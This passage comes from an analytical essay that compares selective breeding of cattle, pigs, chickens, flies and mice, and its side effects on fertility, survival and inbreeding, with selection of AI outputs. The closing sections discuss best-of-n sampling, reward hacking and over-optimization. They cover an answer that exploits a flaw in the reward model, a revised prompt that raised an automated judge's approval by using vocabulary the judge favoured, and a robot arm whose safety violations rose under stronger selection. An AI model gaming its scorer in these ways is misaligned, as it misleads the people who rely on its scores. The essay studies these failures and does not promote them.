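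García-Ruiz and colleagues also estimated selection differentials, which measure how far the chosen parents' genetic merit exceeds the average for animals born in the same year. The differentials for milk, fat and protein stayed fairly stable, with modest recent increases, while those for fertility, productive life and udder health changed most. Breeders were therefore selecting only a little harder for milk in each generation, but the generations had become much shorter.

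Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, extended the analysis to the whole index, which expresses merit as lifetime profit in dollars. They tracked four groups of parents separately: the fathers of bulls, the mothers of bulls, the fathers of cows and the mothers of cows. The yearly gain is the sum of the four differentials divided by the sum of the four generation intervals (the parents' average ages when their offspring are born). For Holsteins, their figures give:

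| Birth years | Sum of differentials | Sum of generation intervals | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | $477 | 23.5 years | $20 |
| 1996–2000 | $468 | 21.9 years | $21 |
| 2001–2005 | $576 | 21.6 years | $27 |
| 2006–2010 | $845 | 21.0 years | $40 |
| 2011–2016 | $1,290 | 14.9 years | $87 |

The yearly gain more than tripled between 2001–2005 and 2011–2016. Larger selection differentials account for a factor of 2.2 and shorter generations for a factor of 1.45.

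The differential can grow because breeders predict merit more accurately, even if they keep the same proportion of animals. *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* reports that genomic data make fertility predictions about 50% more reliable than those based on the parents' merit alone. And breeders in the 1990s may have selected just as hard, but for milk, which would have produced a smaller differential on an index that includes other traits.

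Mothers of cows are the exception, as their differential stayed near $30 throughout because farmers needed most of their heifers to replace old cows. Better fertility has begun to change this. Fricke and Lauber (2023), in *Optimizing use of sexed semen in dairy herds*, explain that cows became fertile enough to produce more heifers than farmers wanted. Many farmers now breed their best cows with semen sorted to produce daughters, and the rest with beef semen. In 2020, about 23% of inseminations of Holstein females used beef semen.

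### Three breeds under different pressure

If strong selection itself caused the decline in fertility, it should have been largest in the breed that improved fastest. The next table shows the same calculation for three American breeds, along with Guinan's estimates of their genetic trends in daughter pregnancy rate.

| Breed | Gain per year, 2001–2005 | Gain per year, 2011–2016 | Genetic trend in fertility |
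|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | $27 | $87 | Fell until about 2008–2010, then levelled off or rose slightly |
| Jersey | $24 | $58 | Still falling |
| Brown Swiss | $16 | $28 | Still falling |

The breed under the strongest selection was the only one of the three whose genetic decline in fertility stopped, so the comparison does not support the idea that gentler selection protected fertility. However, three breeds are too few to establish a rule, and Guinan warns that trends in the smaller breeds are hard to interpret. Jersey breeders also have their own index, so they may not have given fertility the same weight.

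Holsteins have regained little of their lost genetic merit for fertility. Guinan estimates that the average cow's genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell by about 15 percentage points between 1975 and 2010, and has stayed near the 2010 level. Bulls' genetic merit has improved slightly since 2008. Improvement can still be slow after a fourfold increase in its rate if the starting rate was close to zero, and fertility traits make up only about 6.5% of Net Merit.

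The size of the earlier decline is uncertain too. Norman and colleagues equate one point of pregnancy rate with a four-day delay, so a 15-point decline would mean a 60-day delay, twice what Ma and colleagues report. Either better management offset part of the genetic decline or the statistical model overestimates it.

### Better genes or better management?

Fricke and Lauber credit much of the recovery to timed insemination. Farmers give cows a series of hormone treatments to make them ovulate at a planned time, then inseminate them without watching for signs of heat. Recent versions raise the pregnancy rate per insemination by about ten percentage points in high-yielding Holsteins.

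Timed insemination explains less of the turnaround in 2002. Norman and colleagues compared herds in 2006 and found that calving intervals were seven days shorter in herds that used it. These herds held about 35% of cows by 2005, so the practice could account for at most about two and a half days of the six-day drop in the national average between 2001 and 2006. It could not explain the rise in conception rate, because that rate was two percentage points lower in those herds than in herds that relied on spotting heat. The comparison may understate the benefit of timed insemination, however, because herds that already had fertility problems may have been more likely to adopt it.

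Management looks more important after 2010. According to Ag Proud, Holsteins needed 2.5 inseminations per conception in 2010 and 2.0 in 2020, while Jerseys went from 2.2 to 1.9. Jersey genetic merit for fertility was falling for much of that time, so better genes probably did not cause the Jersey improvement. If better management did, and it helped Holsteins equally, it accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 improvement in Holsteins.

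Estimates of genetic merit are meant to remove such effects but do so imperfectly. In *All-breed single-step genomic best linear unbiased predictor evaluations for fertility traits*, Tabet, Lourenco and colleagues (2024) put the heritability of daughter pregnancy rate at 1.4% and name changing management as one reason fertility is hard to evaluate. Peñagaricano and colleagues add that bulls may rank differently depending on whether their daughters' records come from timed insemination or heat detection.

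The evidence that a broader breeding goal restored cows' fertility is therefore weaker than the national figures suggest. It better supports the narrower claim that the genetic decline in Holstein fertility stopped after breeders changed the goal and did not resume when selection became much faster. Milk yield also kept rising, so neither selection pressure nor distance from the 1964 cows predicted what happened to fertility after 2002.

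### Inbreeding since 2009

Inbreeding is the side effect that clearly got worse in Holsteins. Geneticists can estimate it from pedigrees or from DNA. The DNA method measures long stretches where an animal's two copies of a chromosome are identical. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that average inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016 by this method. Pedigree estimates are usually lower because pedigrees cannot trace the most distant shared ancestors. The Bullvine, a trade publication, reports a pedigree average of 9.99% for Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2024.

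*Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle* (Ablondi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2022) studied DNA from 74,485 cows. Inbreeding increased by 0.32 percentage points a year before genomic selection and by 0.70 afterwards. Shorter generations explain part of this faster increase. If Italian generation intervals matched the American ones, the increase per generation grew from about 1.7 points to 2.6, a factor of 1.5, while the increase per year grew by a factor of 2.2.

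Dutch and Flemish Holsteins had similar rates. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* gives 1.8 to 2.8% per generation after 2010, depending on the method. If the rate equals 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, then Ne was only 18 to 28, even though the breed has a huge number of cows. The Norwegian Red has about 210,000 cows and an effective size of about 240.

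Faster genetic gain does not always speed up the loss of genetic diversity. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls from three French breeds before and after genomic selection. Yearly gain rose by 50% in the Montbéliarde, 71% in the Normande and 33% in the Holstein, but only Holsteins lost genetic diversity faster than before. Dutch and Flemish breeders also reduced inbreeding for a time around 2000, after changing their breeding goal and starting to limit how closely the chosen parents were related.

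The losses from inbreeding measured so far are moderate. *Impact of Genome-Wide and Regional Inbreeding on Semen Production Traits* cites a median loss, across many traits, of 0.13% of a trait's average for each percentage point of pedigree inbreeding, so an animal at 10% inbreeding would lose about 1.3%. This is far less than the competitive fitness that inbred fruit flies lost, but rare recessive defects can do much more harm to the animals that inherit them.

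*What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* (Cole, 2025) includes an example that can be used to estimate the milk lost to inbreeding. CDCB adjusts each bull's evaluation for the inbreeding expected in his offspring. In December 2024, the expected inbreeding of one bull's offspring was six percentage points above the breed's, and his adjustment was 441 pounds of milk, or about 33 kg per point. The breed's expected inbreeding rose from 7.5% for cows born in 2015 to 9.4% for cows born in 2020. At 33 kg per point, that increase reduces each cow's milk by about 63 kg, while genetic merit for milk rose by at least 340 kg over the same five years.

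A breeder who counts only milk will therefore accept the inbreeding, but fertility may suffer more. Guinan cites Spanish and Irish studies in which cows that were more inbred were less fertile. Faster inbreeding could therefore undo some of what the broader goal achieved.

### What a per-generation limit would have changed

If American breeders had selected half as strongly for milk from 1964, and the straight-line trends had held, cows in 2004 would have given about 8,800 kg of milk a year, about 2,500 kg less than they did. They would have taken 15 days longer to conceive than in 1964, instead of 30. The delay per extra kilogram of milk would have been the same. But breeders did eventually change the goal, and if they had still done so at the same date, weaker selection would have prevented half the damage to fertility. Norway's example suggests that changing the goal in the 1970s would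 also have protected fertility, probably with a smaller loss of milk.

A limit on selection would have prevented less harm between 1994 and 2009, because selection was beginning to favour fertility. Weaker selection on the broader index would have slowed both the recovery in fertility and the gain in milk.

Much of the acceleration after 2009 would have happened even under a cap on the proportion of animals selected, because such a cap does not limit how accurately breeders predict merit or how soon they replace one generation with the next. Even a stricter cap that held selection differentials at their 2001–2005 level would have allowed a gain of $39 a year, 45% more than in that period, because generations were shorter. If each generation had added as much inbreeding as before, inbreeding would also have built up 45% faster per year. To keep that rate steady, breeders would have had to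 use more bulls, choose less closely related ones or wait longer between generations.

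## Guarding against known costs instead of weakening selection

Adding fertility to the breeding goal, as dairy breeders did, is one of several ways to protect a trait without weakening selection. Breeders can also hold the trait constant, discard the least fertile animals, score the target differently or limit how closely the parents are related. These methods reduce gain or require extra recording, so the fair comparison is with a breeder who gives up about the same amount by selecting more gently.

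### Giving the neglected trait a weight

A selection index combines an animal's scores on several traits into one number, and the breeder ranks the animals by that number. With two traits it is:

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the animal's scores for the target and for fertility, in standard deviations from the average, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights. The best weights depend on what each trait is worth and on the traits' heritabilities and correlations. A valuable trait with low heritability may get only a small weight, because selecting on it changes it little.

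In the earlier worked example, the target had a heritability of 0.3, fertility had a heritability of 0.1, and the genetic correlation between them was −0.3. If the measured scores for the two traits are uncorrelated and the breeder values a standard deviation of each equally, the best weights are about 0.25 for the target and 0.05 for fertility. Selecting on this index slows the fall in fertility but doesn't stop it, because the extra gain in the target is worth more to the breeder than the lost fertility.

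In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog proposed a restricted index, which holds a chosen trait still regardless of its price. One generation of selection changes fertility in proportion to b₁V₁₂ + b₂V₂, where V₁₂ is the genetic covariance of the two traits and V₂ is the genetic variance of fertility. Setting this sum to zero gives:

b₂/b₁ = −V₁₂/V₂ = 0.052/0.1 = 0.52

A standard deviation of fertility therefore counts about half as much as a standard deviation of the target. The gain in the target per generation is:

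R₁ = i × (V₁ + 0.52 × V₁₂) / √(1 + 0.52²) = 0.242 × i

V₁, the genetic variance of the target, is 0.3, and the square root is the standard deviation of the index. Selecting on the target alone gives 0.3 × i, so the restriction costs 19% of the gain. The table shows what each method does on the way to a gain of three standard deviations in the target:

| Method | Gain per generation | Fertility lost per generation | Generations needed | Total fertility lost |
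|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only, p = 10% | 0.527 | 0.091 | 5.7 | 0.52 |
| Target only, p = 20% | 0.420 | 0.073 | 7.1 | 0.52 |
| Index with equal values, p = 10% | 0.500 | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| Restricted index, p = 10% | 0.425 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |

Keeping 20% of the animals instead of 10% slows the gain by almost exactly as much as adding the restriction. Fertility still falls by half a standard deviation under this weaker selection, but it doesn't fall under the restricted index.

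The restriction greatly reduces the gain when the two traits are more strongly opposed. At a genetic correlation of −0.6, it removes 56% of the gain. At −1, no gain is possible, because every gene that improves the target also lowers fertility in proportion.

It also depends on knowing the correlation, which is hard to estimate and can change as selection proceeds. *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection* uses the four-gene model of Bohren and colleagues to find out when selection can hold the restricted trait constant. If the true correlation is −0.6 but the breeder keeps using weights based on −0.3, fertility falls by a calculated 0.081 standard deviations per generation at p = 10%, nearly as fast as in the table's first row, where fertility had no protection. A breeder who keeps measuring fertility can notice the fall and recalculate the weights.

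### Discarding the least fertile

Frankham, Yoo and Sheldon (1988), in *Reproductive fitness and artificial selection in animal breeding*, wrote that ordinary selection indices had not been adequate to prevent the decline in reproduction. They tried a cruder method that needs no estimate of the genetic correlation. They selected fruit flies for how long the flies took to become drunk when exposed to alcohol. In some lines they bred from all the selected females. In others they first measured the females' reproduction and discarded the worst 4 of every 20. They also kept unselected control lines.

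After 25 generations, alcohol tolerance had increased by a similar amount with and without culling. The lines without culling had a significantly lower competitive index than the culled lines, whose index did not differ significantly from that of the controls or the founding population. The experiment could have missed a small loss in the culled lines. But it had replicate lines of each kind, so chance is a less likely explanation for the difference than in many of the older experiments.

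Such light culling only slightly weakens selection on the target. If a breeder scores 100 females and needs 16 mothers, taking the best 16 gives a selection intensity of 1.52. Taking the best 20 and then discarding 4 for poor reproduction gives 1.40 if fertility is unrelated to the target. That is a reduction of 8% among females, and of about 4% overall if the breeder selects males equally hard and does not cull them.

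The standard formula predicts a worse result. Keeping 80% of the females and culling no males gives an average selection intensity for fertility of about 0.175. At a heritability of 0.1, this raises fertility by 0.018 standard deviations per generation. In the worked example, selection at p = 20% lowers fertility by 0.073, so culling should offset only about a quarter of the loss.

The poultry geneticist R. S. Gowe had predicted in 1983 that culling would do better than this. Frankham (1990), in *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical?*, explains why. Natural selection has already made most harmful alleles rare, and many of them do damage mainly in animals with two copies. Most animals have two copies of only a few such alleles, so the differences in fertility between an average animal and a very good one come largely from luck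 and environment, which offspring do not inherit. The worst animals are more likely to have a genetic defect. Gowe therefore expected the heritability of reproductive traits to be close to zero across the top 80 to 90% of animals and moderate in the bottom 10 to 20%. If so, a breeder gets most of the available benefit by removing the worst few animals.

Gowe discarded chickens with low fertility or hatchability from lines selected for egg production, and apparently prevented the usual decline in both. Frankham indirectly tested whether discarding the worst reproducers should work, using 30 published comparisons in which experimenters had selected a reproductive trait both upward and downward in flies, beetles, mice, quail and chickens. If the harmful variation is mostly among the animals that reproduce worst, downward selection should work better, and it did in 24 of the 30. Realized heritability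 averaged 0.259 downward and 0.173 upward. Inbreeding also lowers fertility and could produce the same result, but the pattern held in 15 of the 18 comparisons whose control populations were as small as the selected ones.

A difference of a third is much smaller than the contrast Gowe predicted. Frankham also noted that nobody had yet directly tested whether the offspring of the least fertile animals inherit more of the difference. The comparisons support the direction of Gowe's argument more than its exact form.

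Culling cannot prevent some harm. Carriers of a recessive lethal may look fertile, although a breeder who counts surviving offspring can catch some that have mated with each other. Culling may also fail to prevent all the harm from inbreeding. In *Effects on heterozygosity and reproductive fitness of inbreeding with and without selection*, Frankham, Smith and Briscoe mated brothers with sisters for seven generations. All 20 lines that they also selected for reproductive fitness survived, compared with 15 of the 20 lines that they did not. But the surviving inbred lines still had a lower competitive index than the founding population.

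### Scoring a whole cage of hens

Sometimes the problem is how breeders measure the target. A hen in a crowded cage may lay well partly because she pecks her cagemates or drives them away from the feed. A breeder who scores each hen only on her own eggs misses the eggs that her cagemates fail to lay because of her.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, scored whole cages of hens instead. He housed the daughters of each male together and kept or rejected the whole family, so a hen that injured her sisters lowered her own chance of being selected. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living one to a cage. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived about twice as long.

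Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which is surprisingly fast. Muir did not keep unselected hens in the crowded cages, so better conditions could account for part of it. He also did not breed a line selected hen by hen under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from scoring families. Selecting individual hens less strictly would have slowed the rise in aggression where it helped a hen to lay, but it would also have slowed the rise in egg production. Family selection can itself cause inbreeding, because breeders choose parents in groups of sisters.

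### Counting piglets on the fifth day

Danish pig breeders also changed the score without weakening selection when, in 2004, they began selecting for the number of piglets alive on the fifth day instead of the number born. The number born has an unfavourable genetic correlation with mortality, but Nielsen and colleagues found that the number alive on day five has a favourable one (−0.43 in Danish Landrace pigs), so selecting for it should lower mortality. By 2010 breeding had added an estimated 1.3 piglets to Landrace litters and cut mortality by 4.7 percentage points. In Yorkshires it had added 1.9 piglets and cut mortality by 5.9 points.

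Ordinary farms benefited less. *Genetic and phenotypic time trends of litter size, piglet mortality* (2023), written by people from breeding companies and industry bodies, gives average Danish figures for three years. The table adds 2024 figures from the Danish Agriculture and Food Council's *Denmark publishes national average production data for 2024* (2025). Deaths include stillbirths, and the 2024 litter size is calculated from the number weaned and the death rate.

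| Year | Piglets born per litter | Share that died | Deaths per litter | Weaned per litter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11.5 | 18% | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 2005 | 14.9 | 23% | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| 2016 | 18.0 | 22% | 3.9 | 14.1 |
| 2024 | 20.3 | 22% | 4.4 | 15.9 |

Between 1992 and 2005, litters grew by 0.26 piglets a year, and each extra piglet born came with about 0.4 extra deaths. Between 2005 and 2016, they grew slightly faster, by 0.28 a year, with fewer than 0.2 extra deaths per extra piglet. If breeders had kept the old score and selected on it more gently, farms would have taken longer to reach 18 piglets per litter, and at the earlier ratio about 4.6 of those piglets would have died instead of 3.9. Farm management also changed over these years, and the figures come from different surveys, so the new score may not explain the whole improvement.

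Breeders could still improve the new score as much by increasing births as by reducing deaths. A sow with 18 piglets of which 4 died scored the same as a sow with 15 of which 1 died. The score also left out deaths after the fifth day. After reviewing the breeding goal in 2018, researchers at Aarhus University suggested giving survival more weight than litter size. In 2022 the breeders replaced the single score with two traits, the total number born and the survival rate.

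B.T.'s *Dødeligheden blandt pattegrise faldt en anelse sidste år* (2026) reports that mortality on farms then fell to 20.3% in 2025, still above the 1992 level. The animal welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse doubted that breeding had changed, because the figure has gone up and down for years. The timing gives some support to that doubt. If improved animals still take about four years to reach ordinary farms, most of the effect of the 2022 goal would appear only after 2025.

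In the latest forecast for DanBred, the company that breeds these pigs, litter size stays nearly constant. Bønløkke (2026), in *Ny prognose viser et balanceret avlsmål*, reports that piglet survival, sow survival and sows' ability to care for their young are expected to make up 69% of total genetic progress in the coming years. The breeders have in effect capped litter size, the original target, while still selecting hard for other traits.

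Results from other breeding herds suggest that litters can also keep growing while survival improves. *Genetic and phenotypic time trends of litter size, piglet mortality* describes one company's maternal lines between 2012 and 2022, in which breeding raised litter size by an estimated 2.8 piglets and cut stillbirths by about half a piglet per litter. The unfavourable genetic correlation persisted, and large litters lost more piglets than small ones in every year. Companies have an interest in presenting such figures, and these came from breeding herds, which in Denmark did better than ordinary farms.

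### Limiting how closely the parents are related

Selecting on any score will cause inbreeding if the best animals all come from a few families. Breeders control this with optimal contribution selection, which decides how many offspring each animal should have. It maximizes average merit while keeping the parents' average kinship within a limit. The kinship of two animals is the inbreeding coefficient that their offspring would have, so limiting it controls future inbreeding directly.

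Suppose a breeder wants two bulls. The best two are full brothers, each two standard deviations above average, and the third best is unrelated to them and 1.8 above average. An animal that is not inbred has a kinship of 0.5 with itself, full brothers have a kinship of 0.25, and unrelated animals have a kinship of zero. If the breeder uses the brothers equally, the average kinship over all pairings, including each bull with himself, is 0.375. Replacing one brother with the unrelated bull lowers this by a third, to 0.25, while the bulls' average merit drops by only 5%, from 2.0 to 1.9 standard deviations above average. Gentler selection also tends to lower kinship, but by admitting mediocre animals from every family, including families already overrepresented among the parents.

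Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013), in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, tested an extreme version in white-footed mice, selecting on kinship alone. Each generation they bred 20 pairs, choosing the mice with the fewest relatives in the population. Over 18 generations, these lines had effective population sizes of 37 and 44, compared with 28 and 29 in lines with randomly chosen parents. Inbreeding reached 20 to 23%, compared with 27% in the random lines. The number of parents was the same, so the whole difference came from which mice the experimenters chose.

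Choosing parents with low kinship does not address a genetic correlation between traits, because unrelated parents can all carry genes for high yield and poor fertility.

### Breeding mice to be calm

Lacy and colleagues also selected two lines of mice against two repetitive behaviours. Many caged mice repeatedly somersault off the wire lid or gnaw at its bars, and the researchers took both habits as signs of stress in animals that had adapted badly to captivity. They filmed each generation's candidates at night, timed both behaviours over ten minutes, and bred from the mice with the lowest totals. They expected this to produce calmer mice that coped better with captivity.

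The somersaulting almost disappeared within six generations, but reproduction deteriorated. In one selected line, the total weight of young weaned per pair fell by 29% over 18 generations. The other selected line died out in the ninth generation, when its last two pairs produced no litters. In three of the four lines without this selection, the weight of young weaned per pair rose by about 70%.

In those unselected lines, somersaulting, the trait Lacy and colleagues had chosen to remove, became two to three times as common within eight generations. Mothers that somersaulted more were more likely to breed and had larger litters and heavier young. Each extra minute of somersaulting in the ten-minute test was associated with about 4.6 more grams of weaned young, in a population that began at roughly 40 grams per pair. Lacy and colleagues could not tell whether the behaviour itself helps in captivity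 or merely accompanies something useful, such as a generally active temperament.

Inbreeding probably sped up the extinction but cannot be the main cause, because the line died out after its average inbreeding had passed about 15%, while other lines survived 20 to 30%. There were only two selected lines, so chance could have exaggerated the contrast. When the researchers allowed for differences between replicate lines, the only reliable difference between selected and unselected mice was in how the share of pairs that bred had changed.

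The selection was mild by breeders' standards. The surviving line weaned about 86 mice per generation, and the researchers kept 40 as parents, nearly half. The line that died out weaned so few that the researchers soon had to use every available pair. Keeping half the animals did not protect the mice from the effects of a badly chosen target. The researchers recorded every litter, so they knew about the breeding problems, but they did not consider them when choosing parents. Culling poor breeders might have helped while there were mice to spare, though some of the somersaulting would have remained.

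### Costs that nobody records

An index, a cull or a new score can protect only what somebody measures. Danish breeders changed their breeding goal in 2004 and again in 2022 in response to piglet deaths, but they didn't add sow survival until 2024, according to 3tres3's *Every pig counts when it comes to your profit*. In 2024, 14.4% of Danish sows died.

Protecting one trait can increase the harm to another. Suppose the worked example includes a third trait that nobody records, such as resistance to a disease, with the same heritability as fertility and the same correlation of −0.3 with the target, but no genetic correlation with fertility. Selection on the target alone lowers resistance by 0.52 standard deviations by the time the target has gained three, whatever proportion is selected. Under the restricted index, the loss is 0.57 because the programme needs more generations to make the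 same gain. If resistance and fertility instead have a positive genetic correlation of 0.3, holding fertility still also partly protects resistance, and the loss falls to 0.40.

This favours broad measures such as survival or the number of offspring raised, which many kinds of illness and defect would lower. But even a broad measure reflects only the conditions in which breeders take it. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* describes 23 fruit fly populations kept for 50 generations in comfortable laboratory conditions without artificial selection. Some of the large populations had become fitter in those conditions. In harsher conditions meant to resemble the wild, all 23 had 64 to 86% lower reproductive fitness than the controls. Similarly, Danish piglet mortality fell in the breeding herds in the 2010s but later rose on ordinary farms.

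A quantilizer's bound, by contrast, also covers costs that nobody has named or measured, but it weakens too quickly over the generations to help breeders much. Gentle selection mainly slows the growth of an unrecorded cost, which leaves more time in which somebody might start recording it.

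## Whether breeding is a fair test for AI systems

Developers often choose an AI system's outputs much as breeders choose parents. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model's ordinary answers correspond to the herd and the score to the target trait. Taking the best of 10 answers is close to keeping the top 10% of animals.

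### Best-of-n sampling as truncation selection

Best-of-n is slightly milder than truncation selection at p = 1/n, because ten random answers include none from the model's top 10% about 35% of the time. Taylor's bound still applies. An answer can be chosen only if the model draws it in one of n tries, so selection makes it at most n times as likely as before.

The table assumes normally distributed scores. Its last column adds an "exploit", an answer that gets the top score through a flaw in the reward model and appears once in 1,000 tries.

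| n | Gain from keeping the top 1/n | Gain from best-of-n | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 63% |

Selecting the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles the gain in score but makes the exploit about 63 times as likely. In the breeders' formula, the unselected trait changes in proportion to the target, so the side effect per unit of gain is the same at any selection intensity. In this example, the harm comes from one answer at the top of the ranking, so milder selection does much less harm per unit of gain.

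That advantage can disappear over repeated rounds. Suppose a developer trains the model to reproduce exactly the mix of answers that selection kept, then selects again. The best of ten answers that were each the best of ten is the best of 100. Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore equal one best-of-1,000 selection from the original model, and ten rounds of best-of-2 equal one best-of-1,024 selection. The gentler programme ends with about the same gain and the same 63 to 64% chance of the exploit. This holds for any kind of harm, as long as training reproduces the selected mix perfectly and the reward model stays the same.

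Real training copies imperfectly and can produce answers that the original model would practically never have given, just as selected flies came to exceed every founder. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes selecting among a fixed model's answers, which has no lasting effect, from making changes that carry over to later use. In one commercial system, a revised prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The same flaw would affect every later answer written with that prompt.

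### How quality changes as n grows

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true quality of the selected answer first rises and then falls as n increases, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list three other possible patterns in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*: quality can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

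Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that stronger selection can lower quality only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse on average. If the reward model's errors follow a normal curve and are equally large for good and bad answers, more sampling always helps. If very large errors are fairly common, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and selection does no better than picking at random. Selection can do worse than random if the errors are largest for the worst answers.

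Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough formula for the point where wrong answers start to win. Suppose right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. If μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation, with subscripts for right and wrong answers, the turning point is near:

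n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively, n* is about 7. Lowering the standard deviation of wrong answers to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. A developer who slightly misjudges how much the scores vary could therefore set the limit hundreds of times too high or too low.

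Over-optimization was uncommon in the real data that Gui and colleagues examined. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing computer code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These tests could not detect a decline that begins beyond 32 answers. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), quality also fell at large n when the reward model was weak.

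Khattar and colleagues measured safety as well as success. They simulated a robot arm on 60 tasks, such as handing over a can without touching a person's hand. At each step the robot's control model generated up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicted the results and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers then added errors to the simulator's predictions.

Averaged over all tasks and types of error, stronger selection still helped a little. Going from 1 proposal to 75 raised the share of attempts that succeeded safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%. But stronger selection made some tasks much less safe. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of attempts to 80% as the number of proposals went from 5 to 50, although the robot completed the task every time. The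 researchers chose this task because it showed the effect strongly, and the percentages are based on only ten attempts per setting.

### Does softer selection keep more of the gain?

Developers can weaken selection by drawing fewer answers or by using soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. The setting β controls how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β with 75 proposals. The table compares ordinary selection with the softer setting they highlighted for each type of error.

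| Simulator error | Safe success, ordinary | Safe success, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Softer selection gave both more success and fewer violations in all three cases. Breeders rarely get both by selecting more gently. But the differences are small for 600 attempts per setting, the best β varied with the type of error, and the softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection. Two of the soft results also beat the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with an accurate simulator. Either chance contributed, or softer selection was also compensating for flaws in the scoring rule, which covered only the next five steps.

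Gui and colleagues compared soft selection with a cap on n. In the six bad combinations, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over n = 32, but the average improvement across all 65 combinations was less than one point. The researchers chose each cap using questions with known correct answers and tested it on other questions. A developer who sets the cap this way therefore has to measure true quality, just as a breeder has to record fertility to protect it.

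### Distance from the original model

A developer can also limit how far a system may move from the original model. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the new system and the original are to give each answer, and averages the difference in bits over the new system's answers. A quantilizer with q = 10% makes every remaining answer ten times as likely, so the divergence is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. For best-of-10, it is at most about 2.0 bits.

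Distance from the original model alone does not determine harm, as Wahi argues. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and strong selection is harmless. A system can also stay close to the original and still do a great deal of harm. If the original model gives an exploit once in 1,000 tries, a quantilizer at 10% can give it at most 1% of the time. Another system at the same distance of 3.3 bits could give it about 43% of the time by making all its other answers less likely.

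Developers commonly train language models with a KL limit, which applies only to the average across answers. A quantilizer limits every answer separately, so evidence that KL limits fail would not automatically count against quantilizers.

### When a limit makes a flawed goal useful

Marklund and colleagues use a KL penalty in their March 2026 result on constrained capability. The agent starts from a set of baseline plans that are safe but not very useful. It then chooses how likely to make each plan by maximizing:

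λ × (expected score) − (KL divergence from the baseline)

The setting λ measures optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random from the baseline plans, and as λ grows the agent increasingly favours high-scoring plans.

The paper proves that, however little information the designer provides about what they want, some score and some value of λ do better than the baseline. The only condition is that some baseline plans are sometimes better than others. The reason resembles the correlated response in breeding. For small λ, true value changes by about λ times the covariance between score and true value among the baseline plans, so a small λ increases true value if higher-scoring plans are better on average.

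In the earlier example of a language model with a good answer, a mediocre one and a rare hack, average acceptability under this rule rises from 0.74 with no pressure to 0.86 at λ = 30. It then falls to 0.78 at λ = 100 and 0.43 at λ = 300, as the hack displaces the other two answers.

The theorem establishes only that a useful combination exists. It does not establish that every flawed score has a safe and useful setting, how large the improvement is, or how to find λ without knowing true value. The companion result is that a very capable agent needs an impractical amount of information to be safe. Its basic form makes the strong assumption that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar outcomes. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that are equally good, but leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

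An earlier model, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), closely resembles the theory that an animal's traits compete for resources. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being, but score only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

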